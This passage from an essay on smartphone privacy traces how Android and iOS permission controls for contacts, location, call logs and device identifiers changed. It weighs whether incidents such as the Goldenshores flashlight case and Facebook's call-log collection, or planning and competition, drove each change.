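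Users who select which contacts to share still can't control what an app does with them afterwards, so Smith's objection applies to every contact they share. Selection does reduce the number of people affected, most of whom never used the app or had any say in the decision. It also hurts apps that rely on finding a new user's friends, though not equally, because Apple let apps that already had a user's permission keep full access to that user's contacts in iOS 18. An established social network could then continue reading address books that a new competitor might see only in part.

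Google's equivalent, the Android Contact Picker, arrived with Android 17 in 2026. The user chooses one or more people from a system list, and the app receives only those entries. The app can also request only certain details, such as phone numbers, instead of the full record. This access is temporary, but an app may save what it receives, and Google advises developers to do so immediately.

Developers could easily ignore the picker if every app could still request the full contact list, so Google is adding a store rule. In April, Manuel (2026) announced in *Boosting user privacy and business protection with updated Play policies* that Google would reserve the full contacts permission for apps that cannot function without it. Developers of apps built for Android 17 or later must explain to Google why the picker is not enough. Google originally set a deadline of 28 October 2026 but now plans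 for the policy to take effect on 27 January 2027.

Google's *Understanding restricted permissions with minimum scope alternatives* lists many acceptable reasons for requesting the whole address book, including call screening, backups, and AI assistants that need to look up a contact when told to email or call someone. Inviting a friend or choosing whom to pay will not normally qualify. "Friend matching", which Google describes as telling users which of their real-world contacts are already on a service, does qualify, and it is the purpose Morin gave for Path's uploads. An app like Path could therefore still apply for this access, but it would have to justify the request to Google and then get the user's permission.

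In the announcement, Manuel presents the change as a way to build trust and protect privacy, and mentions no scandal. Google may also have been responding to competition, since Android Authority noted while the picker was in development that Apple had made a similar change the year before. But Apple leaves the main decision to iPhone users, who choose how much of the address book an app may see, whereas Google first decides which Android apps in its store may ask for all of it.

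## Location: the flashlight app case of 2013 and the move to runtime prompts

Unlike iPhone apps, Android apps got access to a user's location at installation until Google switched to runtime prompts in Android 6, in 2015. Less than two years earlier, the FTC had accused the maker of a popular flashlight app of sending users' locations to advertising networks without telling them. The case involved the same data on the same system, so it looks like a plausible cause of the change, but Google loosened its controls twice within about six months of the FTC's announcement, and researchers had shown more than a year before the announcement that install-time permissions worked badly.

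### The charges against Goldenshores

Brightest Flashlight Free lit up an Android phone's screen and camera flash. Its maker, Goldenshores Technologies of Moscow, Idaho, had offered it since at least February 2011, and people had downloaded it tens of millions of times from Google's Play store. According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Goldenshores Technologies, LLC, and Erik M. Geidl*, the app also sent third parties, including advertising networks, each phone's precise location along with a persistent device identifier, a code that stays the same over time. A company that received both could recognize the phone in each new report and build a record of where its owner went.

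One charge concerned Goldenshores' privacy policy, which did not tell users that the app sent their location and identifier to anyone else. The policy did tell them that the company might collect technical information to provide updates and support, and to check that they were complying with the licence.

The other charge concerned the licence agreement people saw when they first opened the app, which had buttons marked "Accept" and "Refuse". The FTC alleged that the app was already sending their data while they read the agreement, and that pressing "Refuse" could not prevent this.

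Both charges against Goldenshores were for deception, not for getting around Android's permissions. An Android app needed permission to read the phone's precise location, so everyone who installed Brightest Flashlight from the store had accepted a list that included that permission. The FTC pointed out that such lists showed what an app could access but not whether it would share the data. A runtime prompt would not have revealed the sharing either, but users could have refused location access and still used the light.

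eWeek's *FTC Response to Privacy-Violating Flashlight App May Signal Big Changes* (2013) quotes two lawyers at Morrison Foerster, D. Reed Freeman Jr. and Adam Fleisher, who found it noteworthy that the FTC had acted over an omission and over disclosures that appeared only in a privacy policy and a licence. They thought developers would now have to tell users prominently, and in advance, about any use of sensitive data that might surprise them.

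### What the order required

The FTC announced the settlement on 5 December 2013 and approved the final order after public comment. The order barred Goldenshores and its manager, Erik Geidl, from misrepresenting how they collected and shared personal information, or how much control users had over it. It also required them to delete the personal information they had collected through the app. With certain exceptions, these terms would last 20 years, according to the FTC's *Goldenshores Technologies, LLC and Erik M. Geidl; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2013).

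Before collecting location again, Goldenshores had to give users a just-in-time disclosure, a notice that appears at the moment it matters, and get their express consent. According to Kelley Drye's *FTC Settles With Android Mobile App Developer Over Material Omission* (2013), the notice had to explain how and why the app would use the person's location, and name the third parties, or the specific kinds of third party, that would receive it. It also had to appear on a separate screen from the licence and the privacy policy.

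The order imposed no fine, although each later violation could carry a penalty of up to $16,000, and it did not require Google to do anything. Location stayed in the same permission tier on Android, and other flashlight apps could still get access to it at installation. In effect, the FTC made one developer build a prompt that the operating system lacked. If the case changed Android, it did so indirectly, by putting pressure on Google or drawing its engineers' attention to the problem.

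### What FTC staff had asked of platforms

The FTC's staff had already asked Google for something similar. Their report, *Mobile Privacy Disclosures* (February 2013), advised that platforms "should" get express consent before an app accessed someone's location, but only that they should "consider" doing the same for contacts, photos, calendars and recordings. The staff noted that Apple already asked for consent for some of this other data in iOS 6. They wanted platforms to handle consent because every app gets such data through the platform's programming interface, so the platform can give people the same kind of notice each time.

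The report also compared two versions of the "dashboard" it recommended. In iOS 6, users chose a kind of data, saw which apps had access to it, and could turn off access for each app. Android users chose an app and saw its permissions, but the staff didn't describe a way to turn them off.

The staff recognized that a platform might not know what an app shared with third parties, which was the problem with Brightest Flashlight. They suggested that platforms write rules on disclosure and consent into their developer contracts and enforce them.

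All of this was voluntary, and Apple and Google had both declined to join the panel at the FTC's 2012 workshop on the subject. The FTC's staff admitted they lacked information on what the measures would cost platforms.

The Goldenshores order required one developer to give just-in-time notice and get express consent, both of which FTC staff had recommended to platforms in a report ten months earlier. Google would therefore have learned little from the order about what the FTC wanted. The February report probably put more pressure on Google, because it addressed platforms directly and described the remedy.

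### Google removes App Ops

Google's first relevant move after the settlement was to remove App Ops, the hidden Android screen that had let people deny an app their location. The removal came days later, in Android 4.4.2. EFF named Brightest Flashlight among the apps that people might want to use without sharing their location, and advised anyone who considered this especially important not to install the update. EFF conceded that this left them with a bad choice, because the update also fixed security flaws.

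Google had been trying to close App Ops for months, so the removal was not a reaction to the case. CommonsWare's *App Ops Activity Out of AOSP* (2013), posted on 13 August, reported that the Google engineer Dianne Hackborn had disabled the screen in Android's public source code. CommonsWare's *App Ops Developer FAQ Updated* (2013) confirmed that people could still open it in Android 4.4 that November, by a slightly different route.

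*Google clears up App Ops confusion* (John F, 2013) quotes Hackborn's explanation that the App Ops screen was a tool for engineers working on Android. She said Google did not intend to give users "a big bunch of undifferentiated knobs". Google removed the switches but kept the system behind them because it had other uses, such as recording when apps accessed location so that Android's new location settings could display it.

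This gives the planning explanation some support. Google had working software for refusing individual permissions by the summer of 2013, before the FTC announced its case, so the case cannot have prompted that work. But Hackborn would not speculate about what form such controls might take for ordinary users, which does not suggest a firm plan. CommonsWare, which publishes guides for Android developers, was more confident in August. It expected App Ops or something like it to return, and advised developers to prepare for users blocking permissions they had already granted.

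### The Play Store asks less often

In June 2014 Google changed how its store presented permissions. Gerber, Volkamer and Renaud explain in *Usability versus Privacy instead of Usable Privacy* that people installing an app had previously seen a list of the dangerous permissions it requested. After the change, they saw only the groups those permissions belonged to. Google said it aimed to make it easier for people to decide whether to install an app.

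A user who accepted a permission group also accepted any other permission in it that the app requested later. For example, if an app could already read files in the phone's USB storage, an update could let it change them without asking the user. The same rule let an app move from approximate to precise location, because both permissions belonged to one group. The Hacker News (2014) quotes Google's explanation that people with automatic updates "won't need to review or accept these permissions" if they had already accepted the group.

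For someone who already had the app, these extra permissions moved from the install-time tier to the automatic one. Six months after the flashlight case, Google had made it easier for an installed app to get more precise location data.

Gerber and colleagues also objected that the installation screen showed only 12 of the 13 permission groups. People had to scroll to the bottom of the app's store page to find a link to the thirteenth, called "Other". The wording had also become less personal, with "Your location" shortened to "Location". And because the screen displayed only groups, an app requesting four permissions from one group appeared to request less than an app requesting one from each of two groups.

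They found press coverage in specialist technology media but none in widely read general outlets. The pressure explanation can account for this episode, since Google had little to lose from a change that few people noticed. The planning explanation fits less well if the plan was to make Android steadily stricter, but it fits better if part of the plan was to interrupt people less.

### The research on install-time warnings

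By then there was good evidence that most people ignored the install-time list. *Android Permissions*, a 2012 University of California, Berkeley study by Felt, Ha and colleagues, tested whether users noticed the list, understood it and acted on it. The researchers surveyed 308 Android users online and interviewed 25 people in a laboratory, where they asked each one to find and install an app on their own phone.

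In both studies, 17% of participants paid attention to permissions during an installation. In the laboratory, 42% did not know that the permissions existed.

The researchers showed each survey respondent three permission warnings, chosen at random from 11, and asked what each would allow an app to do. Only 3% answered all three questions correctly. The laboratory participants did better, but only 24% had a competent understanding. The researchers themselves had written one question on the assumption that the camera permission did not give access to existing photos, but later discovered that any Android app could view or edit the photo library without a permission.

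Most survey respondents said they had at least once decided against an app because of its permissions. In the laboratory, only 20% of participants could describe a specific instance in detail. The lower figure is probably more reliable, since people tend to overstate their concern about privacy when asked directly.

The laboratory sample was small, so 17% of it amounts to about four people. However, the researchers recruited one group through advertisements inside Android apps and the other through the classified-ads site Craigslist, and both groups produced the same figure for attention. Felt and colleagues concluded that the system was neither a total success nor a complete failure, because the minority who understood permissions might warn others in app reviews. They could have seen that a flashlight app requested location, but the permission list did not show where the app sent it.

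Gerber and colleagues mention another criticism, that people saw the list only after they had pressed "install", when they had already made up their minds. Google had assumed in its documentation that people would still be deciding at that point.

These findings fit the 2015 change better than the flashlight case does. They concerned a weakness in how people approved all Android apps, and Google's remedy applied to all dangerous permissions. They also predate the flashlight case and match the account Google's engineers later gave of the change.

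### Android 6 asks while the app is running

Google previewed Android 6, then called Android M, in May 2015. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Android M and Privacy* lists eight groups of permissions that users could now control: calendar, camera, contacts, location, microphone, phone, text messages and sensors. If a user refused a request, the app could explain its reasons and ask again, but the second prompt included an option to block further requests. For the first time, someone using an ordinary Android phone could refuse a flashlight app's request for location and still use the flashlight.

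Google's stated reasons had as much to do with convenience as with privacy. Lake told developers that, besides the advantages for people installing an app, updates needing new permissions would no longer have to wait for users to accept them. The store's 2014 change had removed some of the same delays by not asking users at all, while runtime prompts removed them and still let users refuse.

Android Authority reported that Lockheimer hoped the new system would break what he called "finger memory", the habit people had formed of accepting permissions without reading them. Felt and colleagues had measured something close to this. Lake mentioned no scandal in the announcement, although a company has an obvious reason to leave one out.

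Android 6 tightened some permissions but gave apps internet access automatically. In *Random Musings on the M Developer Preview* (2015), CommonsWare complained that Google was taking away some control while granting more. EFF had asked in 2013 for users to be able to cut off an app's network access completely, citing flashlights and wallpapers as apps that didn't need it. Without a connection, a flashlight app could not have sent anyone's location to advertisers, but it also could not have displayed new advertisements, which many free apps depend on for income.

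Device identifiers, the other data in the Goldenshores case, also got weaker protection than location. Android 6 put access to the phone's hardware identifier in the phone group, along with permission to make calls and read call logs, so a user who saw a request about phone calls had little reason to think of tracking. EFF had objected in 2013 that nobody could be expected to know what "read phone state and identity" meant, and had suggested a separate permission for apps to track the user.

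Even so, Android 6 did much of what the FTC's staff had asked of platforms in 2013. It added consent prompts for location and for the other kinds of data where the staff had wanted platforms to consider them. It also offered both kinds of dashboard, so users could change permissions by app or by kind of data. This is what the pressure explanation predicts. But Apple had offered most of these features since 2012, so Google may have been catching up with a competitor or acting on the user studies.

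Those influences are hard to separate, but all of them came before the Goldenshores settlement, which probably had less effect than any of them. The case may have added to the pressure on Google to finish the work, but there is no direct evidence of this in the record.

### A light without the camera

Android 6 also added a function, setTorchMode, that let apps turn on the phone's light without opening the camera or holding the camera permission. Previously, flashlight apps had to open the camera to use the light, so they needed a permission that also allowed them to take pictures. Like the contact picker, setTorchMode gave developers a narrower way to do a common task. It would not have stopped Brightest Flashlight from collecting location, which did not require the camera permission.

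Many people no longer needed a flashlight app by then, because Android had included its own flashlight switch since version 5. Yet hundreds of these apps remained available, and many requested far more permissions than a light requires. In *Flashlight Apps on Google Play Request Up to 77 Permissions*, Corrons used data from the security company Avast to examine 937 flashlight apps that were in Google's store in 2019 or had been there earlier. They requested 25 permissions on average. Avast (2019) reported that 408 apps requested ten or fewer, while 262 requested 50 to 77.

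For comparison, Pew Research Center's *Apps Permissions in the Google Play Store* (2015) found that the average Android app requested five permissions in 2014. The two studies covered different years and kinds of app, so the gap only roughly indicates how unusual flashlight apps were.

Corrons thought a flashlight app could reasonably request access to the light, the lock screen, and the internet for advertisements. But 180 of the apps requested permission to read contacts, 21 to change them, and 77 to record audio. One app requested 61 permissions, although its developer had told users in the store that it requested only a few. Corrons found the same set of permissions in 208 app files, most of them versions of a single app, and concluded that a developer or group of developers was collecting data to share with partners. He classed only seven of the 937 apps as malicious or potentially unwanted,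 partly because the others had asked for their permissions.

However, apps did not necessarily get the access they requested. Corrons wrote that people grant an app its permissions by installing it, but by 2019 runtime prompts let them refuse requests for contacts or audio after installation. The count shows that developers still requested data their apps had no clear use for despite the prompts, but not how many users agreed.

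### Finer choices about location

Android 6 users could deny an app access to their location, but if they allowed it, the app could generally check their location at any time. Apple and Google later split location access into narrower choices.

| Choice for the user | iPhone | Android |
|---|---|---|
| Only while using the app | iOS 8 (2014) | Android 10 (2019) |
| Only this time | iOS 13 (2019) | Android 11 (2020) |
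| Approximate instead of precise | iOS 14 (2020) | Android 12 (2021) |

Apple offered each choice first, so Google always had a competitor's version to follow. But at first, iPhone users saw the "while using" option only if the developer included it. In late 2016, Uber drew criticism when its iPhone app began asking to track riders for up to five minutes after a trip, with no option between constant access and none. In 2017, iOS 11 required any app that asked for constant access to offer "while using" as well. This sequence fits the incident explanation, although the rule applied to every app and the option already existed.

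In December 2018, a *New York Times* investigation traced individual people through location data that apps had passed to other companies. Three months later, Google previewed a separate permission for background location. The article probably did not start that work, because three months is a short time to redesign part of an operating system and Google had been reviewing outside developers' access to data since earlier in 2018.

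In 2020 Google added a store rule that made developers justify their use of background location. Google said it had looked at the apps requesting this access and found that many did not need it. That fits the planning explanation, though by then journalists had also been reporting on the trade in location data for more than a year.

No obvious scandal led platforms to let users share only their approximate location. Android had long had separate permissions for approximate and precise location, but developers decided which one to request. Android 12 let users decide, so that a weather app, for instance, could get the right forecast without learning the user's address. Apple had introduced the same choice a year earlier, so competition is the most likely outside influence.

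## Call logs: Facebook's collection and Google's restrictions of 2018

A phone's call log records whom the owner spoke to, when, and for how long. In 2011 an Android app could read it with only permission to read contacts. By 2020 Google had barred nearly all outside apps from reading it. The best-known incident in that period was the discovery in March 2018 that Facebook had stored years of its users' call records. Google announced its strictest rule less than seven months later, but said the rule resulted from a review that had begun before the discovery.

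### Google splits the contacts permission

Before Android 4.1, an app with permission to read contacts could also read the call log (Gallagher, 2018, *Facebook scraped call, text message data for years from Android phones*). Google separated the two kinds of access in 2012, as shown in the notes that engineers attach to each change, or commit, in Android's public source code.

Android 4.1 separated access to call logs from access to contacts, so apps built for that version needed a separate permission to read call logs. On 5 April, Dianne Hackborn, the engineer who later explained why Google had closed App Ops, added an exemption for apps built for earlier versions. If one of these apps requested contacts, the system would also give it the call log (Hackborn, 2012, *Implement call log permission compatibility*). Her commit records only the exemption, but four days later *Fix ContactsTest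 and ProviderPermissionTest* (Muramatsu, 2012) adjusted Android's automated tests to fit the separate permissions.

The split came two months after the Path scandal, but it looks like routine engineering, since neither note mentions Path or any misuse of call logs.

The exemption let older apps continue to display recent calls, but it also let developers keep bundled access to contacts and call logs by declaring an old target version.

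### One app under each rule

Suppose the developer of a messaging app requests permission to read contacts and also wants the call log. The phone and the app's target version determine what the developer needs and what the user sees.

| Phone and app | What the app needs to read call logs | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| Android 4.0 or earlier | Permission to read contacts | Contacts in the installation list |
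| Android 4.1 to 5.1, app built for an earlier version | Permission to read contacts; the system adds call logs | Contacts and call logs, accepted together at installation |
| Android 4.1 to 5.1, app built for 4.1 or later | A separate call-log permission | Call logs in the installation list only if the developer requested them |
| Android 6 to 8, app built for 6 or later | The call-log permission, in the phone group | A prompt for contacts and another about phone calls |
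| Android 9, app built for 6 or later | The call-log permission, in its own group | A prompt for contacts and another that names call logs |
| Google's store, from January 2019 | To be the default phone app or have an exception from Google | The call-log prompt, but only if Google lets the app request it |
| Android 10 | A place on the system's approved list as well | The same prompt; users cannot add an app to the list |

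The prompt in Android 6 was less informative about call logs than it seemed, because the phone group covered both reading the call log and making calls. Once a user had let the messaging app make calls, the app could get the call log without another prompt.

An app that targeted an old version of Android still got access to contacts and call logs together at installation, even on Android 6. Gallagher estimated that as many as half of Android users still had a system older than Android 6 in March 2018. Those users could not refuse call-log access without giving up the app.

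iPhone users never faced this choice, because Apple had always closed the call log to outside apps.

### Facebook plans to request call logs

In February 2015 Facebook staff discussed adding the call-log permission to the company's Android app. Their messages became public in December 2018, when a committee of the British Parliament published documents from a lawsuit against Facebook. Six4Three, which had made an app for finding bikini photos among a user's Facebook friends, had filed the suit.

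The Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Disinformation and ‘fake news’* quotes a message of 4 February from Michael LeBeau, a Facebook product manager. LeBeau wrote that the growth team planned to add the permission in an update at the end of the month. People would have to accept an Android permissions dialog to get the update. The app would separately ask them to opt in to continuously uploading their call and text history, which Facebook would use to suggest friends and rank posts. LeBeau called the plan "a pretty high-risk thing to do from a PR perspective" but expected the growth team to go ahead.

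According to The Intercept's *Here’s Facebook’s Former “Privacy Sherpa” Discussing How to Harm Your Facebook Privacy*, LeBeau also complained that Android's permission dialogs "tank upgrade rates". Yul Kwon, then Facebook's deputy chief privacy officer, later reported that the growth team's first tests suggested Facebook could "upgrade users without subjecting them to an Android permissions dialog at all". Kwon also indicated that the team had dropped its plan to obtain text messages.

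It is unclear from the messages how the dialog could be avoided. Android Police's *Internal documents suggest Facebook might have exploited Android APIs to collect call* (2018) suggested that Facebook might have relied on the exemption for apps built before Android 4.1. Under that exemption, the app would already have had access to call logs if it could read contacts. But LeBeau expected the new permission to trigger a dialog, which suggests that the app did not yet have that access.

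Another possible explanation, also a guess, is the Play Store's 2014 change to how it handled permission groups. If Facebook's app already had a permission in the same group as call logs, the update would not have needed a dialog. A request for text messages, which belonged to a different group, might still have triggered one. That would fit Kwon's remark about dropping text messages.

The parliamentary committee concluded that Facebook had planned to make it as hard as possible for users to learn about the collection. Facebook rejected this interpretation in its *Response to Six4Three Documents* (2018). It said that it had asked for permission inside Messenger, and that staff had been discussing how this request would interact with Android's own screens. It added, "This was not a discussion about avoiding asking people for permission."

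LeBeau's message partly supports Facebook because it describes an opt-in screen. But Facebook designed that screen and wanted people to agree, whereas Android's dialog had standard wording the app could not change. The Intercept argued that companies design such in-app notices to win consent, and that people easily miss or misread them. The messages are good evidence that Facebook wanted to avoid Android's dialog, but they don't show that it meant to collect call logs without asking at all.

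### What Dylan McKay found in his data

In March 2018, many Facebook users were checking what data the company held about them, after news broke that people linked to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had collected data on 87 million users. Dylan McKay, a New Zealander, downloaded his archive and wrote on Twitter on 21 March, "Somehow it has my entire call history with my partner's mum".

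McKay's archive held about two years of call records from his Android phone, with names, numbers and the length of each call. Sean Gallagher, an editor at the technology site Ars Technica, then checked his own archive. He found call records from a phone he had used in 2015 and 2016, along with text message metadata, such as the recipient and time but not the text. Other users told Ars Technica they had found the same.

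Ars Technica published Gallagher's article on 24 March. Facebook replied the next day with *Fact Check* (2018), which denied that the company had logged anyone's calls without permission. Facebook said the feature was opt-in and existed only in Messenger, starting in 2015, and later in Facebook Lite, a smaller version of the main app. Messenger users could turn it on or choose "learn more" or "not now". Facebook said it did not collect the content of calls or messages and never sold the data.

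Nobody disputes that Facebook stored the records. The disagreement is over whether people had knowingly agreed to it.

The strongest evidence against Facebook's account comes from Gallagher's devices. His Google Play history showed that he had never installed Messenger on them. He had used only the main Facebook app, and said he was never prompted to give access to his calls or texts. Yet his archive held call records from late 2015 to late 2016. Facebook's statement attributed the feature to two apps and did not explain how it could have records from someone who had used neither.

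McKay's case is less clear. He installed Messenger in 2015 and said he had accepted only the permissions needed to install it. But his account depends on his memory of screens he saw up to three years earlier, and people often tap through such screens without reading them.

Facebook's consent screens also changed over time. *Facebook logged SMS texts and phone calls without explicitly notifying users*, a news report preserved by News Sniffer, noted that the screen in Facebook's reply dated from 2016, a year after the feature began. Earlier users had seen different screens. Gallagher described one message from 2016 that invited people to keep "all of your SMS messages in one place" and did not mention that Facebook would store records of them. So even users who opted in may not have known what they were agreeing to.

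### Did Facebook use the 2012 exemption?

Gallagher's article initially gave the exemption as the explanation. An early version, quoted by Price (2018) in *Facebook scraped call text message data for years from Android phones*, said that apps could bypass the 2012 split by declaring an older Android version. It added that Google had deprecated Android 4.0 in October 2017, the month of the latest call records found in users' archives.

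This match is weaker than it looks. Until November 2018, Google's store accepted updates to existing apps that did not declare a recent version, so a developer could probably have kept the exemption for another year. In the two archives that Gallagher's updated article describes in detail, the records stop earlier, in July 2017 and late 2016. Hackborn's exemption also covered only call logs, so it cannot explain how Facebook got the text-message records.

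The dates when the records begin fit the 2015 emails better. McKay's two years of data must have begun around the middle of 2015 and Gallagher's began later that year, both after the update that LeBeau described. If Facebook had been using the exemption since 2012, some users should have found older records, although Facebook might have deleted them. It seems more likely that Facebook requested the call-log permission in the normal way and that Android did little to draw users' attention to the request.

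On 4 April 2018, Engadget (2018) reported that Facebook would delete logs more than a year old and stop storing details the feature did not need, such as the times of calls. Gallagher had asked why Facebook needed years of dates and call lengths to suggest friends. Facebook later said a review had found old records less useful, because people were unlikely to call someone they had last called over a year before.

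The call times were themselves sensitive. EFF objected to the idea that Facebook had taken "just" metadata, because a list of contacts and times can reveal someone's habits and relationships in detail.

### Android 9 gives call logs their own prompt

Google first took call logs out of Android's phone permission group. Hackborn's *Fix issue #78230210* created a separate group with its own prompt to allow the app "to access your phone call logs". The new group held the permissions to read and change the log, and another that let an app see the number being dialled and redirect or cancel the call. Permission to make calls stayed in the phone group, so a user could now let a messaging app place calls without also giving it the call log.

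These permissions kept their "dangerous" protection level, so call logs were no harder for developers to request, but users could now see what they were being asked to allow.

A related commit by Gunn, *Require READ_CALL_LOG permission to see phone numbers in phone state*, closed another route to the same information. Android had included the other person's number when it notified apps of the phone's state, such as ringing, so an app without access to the call log could have built its own by recording each number as calls came in. The commit made Android withhold the number unless the app also had permission to read call logs.

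The public first saw the new call-log group on 6 June 2018, in the third preview of Android 9. Android Police's *New Android P features will keep apps from snooping on your phone* (2018) described it as a way to stop apps from getting information they did not need. CommonsWare's *Random Musings on the P Developer Preview 3* (2018) reported that the phone and call-log groups still had the same icon, so users had to read the text to tell the two requests apart.

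### Google limits call logs to default apps

On 8 October 2018 Google went much further, with a store rule. Bankhead (2018), a product director for Google Play, announced that an app could access call logs only if the user had chosen it as the default app for making calls, and text messages only if it was the default messaging app. Google would begin enforcing the rule 90 days later.

Google's *Project Strobe*, published the same day, presented the rule as one result of a "root-and-branch review" of outside developers' access to data. It listed exceptions, including voicemail and backup apps.

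Google also announced that it would remove some data from the contacts permission. Six years after the split, an app that could read contacts could still see basic information about the user's interactions with them, which let a messaging app, for example, show the most recent contacts. This was much less than a call log, but it still revealed something about whom the user communicated with.

In the same announcement, Bankhead reminded developers that from 1 November, updates to existing apps in Google's store had to declare Android 8 or later, as new apps already did. After that date, an app built for Android 4.0 could keep the 2012 exemption only if its developer stopped updating the app.

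Enforcement began in January 2019. Google said in *Reminder SMS/Call Log Policy Changes* (Bankhead, 2019) that over the next few weeks it would remove apps whose developers had neither dropped the permissions nor submitted a form explaining why they needed them. Developers who had submitted the form got an extension until 9 March.

Google's reviewers considered how much a feature helped users, how central the data was to the app, and whether an average user would understand why the app needed it. They also looked for narrower alternatives. Many apps had requested access to all text messages just to read a code confirming the user's phone number, and Google offered them a function that could read the code without that permission.

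Another criterion was the risk of giving access to every app with the same purpose. A developer who had never misused a call log could therefore lose access because of what other developers might do. With the runtime prompt, each user could decide whether to trust a particular app.

Android 10 added the restriction to the operating system later in 2019, through its approved list, so it could also cover apps from outside Google's store. According to Android's guide for system developers, preinstalled apps join the list automatically. Apps already on a phone when it was upgraded from Android 9 also joined automatically, so the people most likely to have an old app with access to their call log were the least affected.

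### What the restrictions cost

*How we fought bad apps and malicious developers in 2019* (Ahn, 2020) reported in February 2020 that the number of apps accessing call logs and text messages had fallen by 98%. Google said the remaining 2% needed the data for their main function.

This was a far larger effect than a prompt could be expected to have, because it did not depend on users refusing access. But Google did not publish the starting number of apps or separate figures for call logs and texts. The figure counts apps rather than users, so a default dialler on millions of phones counts the same as a rarely used game. People's exposure may therefore have fallen by much more or much less than 98%.

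Google's rule affected Facebook, the company at the centre of the incident. PiunikaWeb's *Facebook no longer accesses SMS call log on Android as Google hardens* (February 2019) reported that Facebook's apps had dropped the permissions. The Android 9 prompt alone might not have led to this, because Facebook could have kept asking for the call log and some users would have kept agreeing.

Some useful apps lost access too. PiunikaWeb mentions call recorders and automation tools, which carry out rules the user has set, such as answering a missed call with a text message. These apps need the data for a purpose their users have chosen, but few people would make one their default phone or messaging app. After someone asked for exceptions on Google's public issue tracker, Google added some of them to its list. Bankhead confirmed that Google had approved more uses in response to feedback and would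 stop allowing some existing ones.

The list of exceptions included backup tools from the start, but their developers still had to go through the review. By mid-January, tens of thousands of developers had changed their apps or submitted the form. Bankhead said Google applied the same criteria to dozens of its own apps. Even so, the rule probably favoured companies whose diallers came with the phone, since many people never change the default.

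### Did the Facebook incident cause the change?

Google's account supports the planning explanation. Google says it began Project Strobe "at the beginning of this year" (2018), and McKay did not post about his call history until late March. If the date is right, the incident cannot have prompted the review. However, Google gave that date in October, when it had reason to present its new rules as its own initiative. News sites such as 9to5Google took the date from Google.

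Google also says that the review found a security flaw in its social network, Google+, in March 2018. The flaw let outside apps see profile details that users had not made public, and may have affected up to 500,000 accounts. If Google is right about the date, the review was under way that month, though not necessarily before McKay's post on the 21st.

Hackborn's commit is better evidence, because she wrote it for other engineers. Its title includes the word "Strobe", and the new group appeared in a public preview four months before Google announced Project Strobe. The change was therefore connected to Strobe before October, and Google did not add it then to make the review look more substantial.

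The date of the commit matters more than its title. The copy published by the e Foundation, which maintains its own version of Android, is undated, but Google's comparisons of successive previews narrow down the date. Android Developers' *API Diff Specification* (2018), generated on 1 June, lists the call-log group among the changes made after the second preview. Google generated the comparison for the second preview on 29 April, according to Android Developers. The group therefore entered Android's public interface about five to ten weeks after McKay's post. Hackborn could have written the code somewhat earlier if Google held it back from the second preview.

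Google could have made this change in response to the scandal in five weeks, because Hackborn mostly moved existing permissions from one group to another and added the text of a prompt. The dates therefore fit the incident explanation, but they fit the planning explanation equally well if engineers had put call logs on their list in January and reached them in May.

The scope of Google's review suggests that the company planned the changes, because a story about call logs would not obviously have prompted all of them. Google also restricted apps' access to Gmail and made them request each kind of Google account data separately. In 2019, Google's *Update on Project Strobe* extended the work to its Chrome browser and to files stored in Google Drive.

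But it might have been a response to Cambridge Analytica, which had shown how much damage a platform could suffer by giving outside developers too much data. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had to testify to Congress about it in April 2018. Google has never said that the scandal influenced Strobe. If the review began in January, the March revelations cannot have started it, though they could have made it more ambitious.

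The Android measures are also narrower than one would expect from a general review. Google's first announcement covered call logs, text messages and information about recent contacts, which closely matches the data in the Facebook story. Perhaps Google would have started there anyway, because these are among the most private data on a phone. But if Google was already conducting a review and the incident pushed it towards call logs, that would explain both the breadth of Strobe and the choice of Android permissions.

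Earlier exposure had not led Google to impose restrictions. Google had known since 2012 that older apps got call logs along with contacts, because it had written the exemption. Facebook faced public criticism in 2016 over how it asked for access to text messages, according to Gallagher, but Google did not impose its restrictions until 2018. The pressure explanation can account for the different response that year, since the 2018 discovery came while Congress was already investigating how Facebook handled data.

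Pressure may also help explain why Google went from a new prompt in June to a near-ban in October. In July, a US House committee included Gallagher's article in the documents for a hearing, so legislators had noticed Android's part in the collection. No document connects their attention to Google's decision, and Google may have planned from the start to add the prompt first and the store rule later.

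Google probably chose the day of the October announcement because of a newspaper story. It had kept the Google+ flaw quiet since March and justified this by saying it had found no evidence of misuse. Droid Life reported that Google announced Strobe just as the *Wall Street Journal* was publishing an article about the flaw. Google must have worked out the call-log rule before that day, because it published detailed developer guidance with it, but it may have announced the rule earlier than planned so that the news would include something besides the flaw.

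The internal Facebook emails did not contribute to these changes, because Parliament published them two months after Google announced the rule. Internal report 78230210, which Hackborn's commit closed, is the document most likely to settle whether McKay's discovery prompted the new group. If someone at Google opened the report before 21 March 2018, the discovery did not prompt the group. A later date would leave both explanations open.

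## Incidents that changed nothing, and changes that had no incident

Path, the flashlight app and Facebook's call logs are famous partly because a stricter permission followed each one. Scandals that a platform ignored or took years to act on could contradict that pattern, and so could restrictions that a platform introduced when nobody was complaining.

### Device identifiers: nine years from exposure to restriction

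Every phone has serial numbers that its owner cannot change. The best known is the IMEI, which identifies the handset to mobile networks. Advertising companies can use it, like the identifier in the flashlight case, to recognize the same phone, even across different apps.

In 2010 researchers from Intel Labs, Penn State and Duke University built TaintDroid, a modified version of Android that labels private data and tracks it through an app until it leaves the phone. According to the security news site HITB, the researchers picked 30 apps at random from 358 popular ones. Nine of the 30 sent out the phone's IMEI, and seven of those did not mention this in their licence agreements.

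Campus Technology's *TaintDroid Research Exposes Risks of Mobile Apps* (2010) reported that 15 of the apps sent users' locations to advertising servers. The researchers flagged 105 transmissions of private data in all and judged 37 of them clearly legitimate. The other 68, from 20 apps, are the "potential misuse" that *TaintDroid* (2010) describes. The project's site, TaintDroid's *Realtime Privacy Monitoring on Smartphones*, lists coverage of the findings by the BBC, Wired and others on 29 September 2010.

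On 18 December the *Wall Street Journal* published a larger test. It covered 50 Android apps, 50 iPhone apps and the newspaper's own iPhone app, according to Android Central's *WSJ reports smartphone apps can (and do) track user data*. Soltani's *Mobile Privacy and Security* reports that 56 of the 101 apps sent the phone's unique identifier to other companies without users' awareness or consent, and that 47 sent its location. Fortune's *How the iPhone spills your secrets* (2010) singled out Grindr, a dating app for gay and bisexual men, which gave its users' phone identifiers and coordinates to three advertising networks.

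Both tests used popular apps, and TaintDroid's sample included only apps that could use location, the camera or the microphone, so the percentages do not apply to apps in general. But two separate groups, one of them a national newspaper, had found the same practice within three months.

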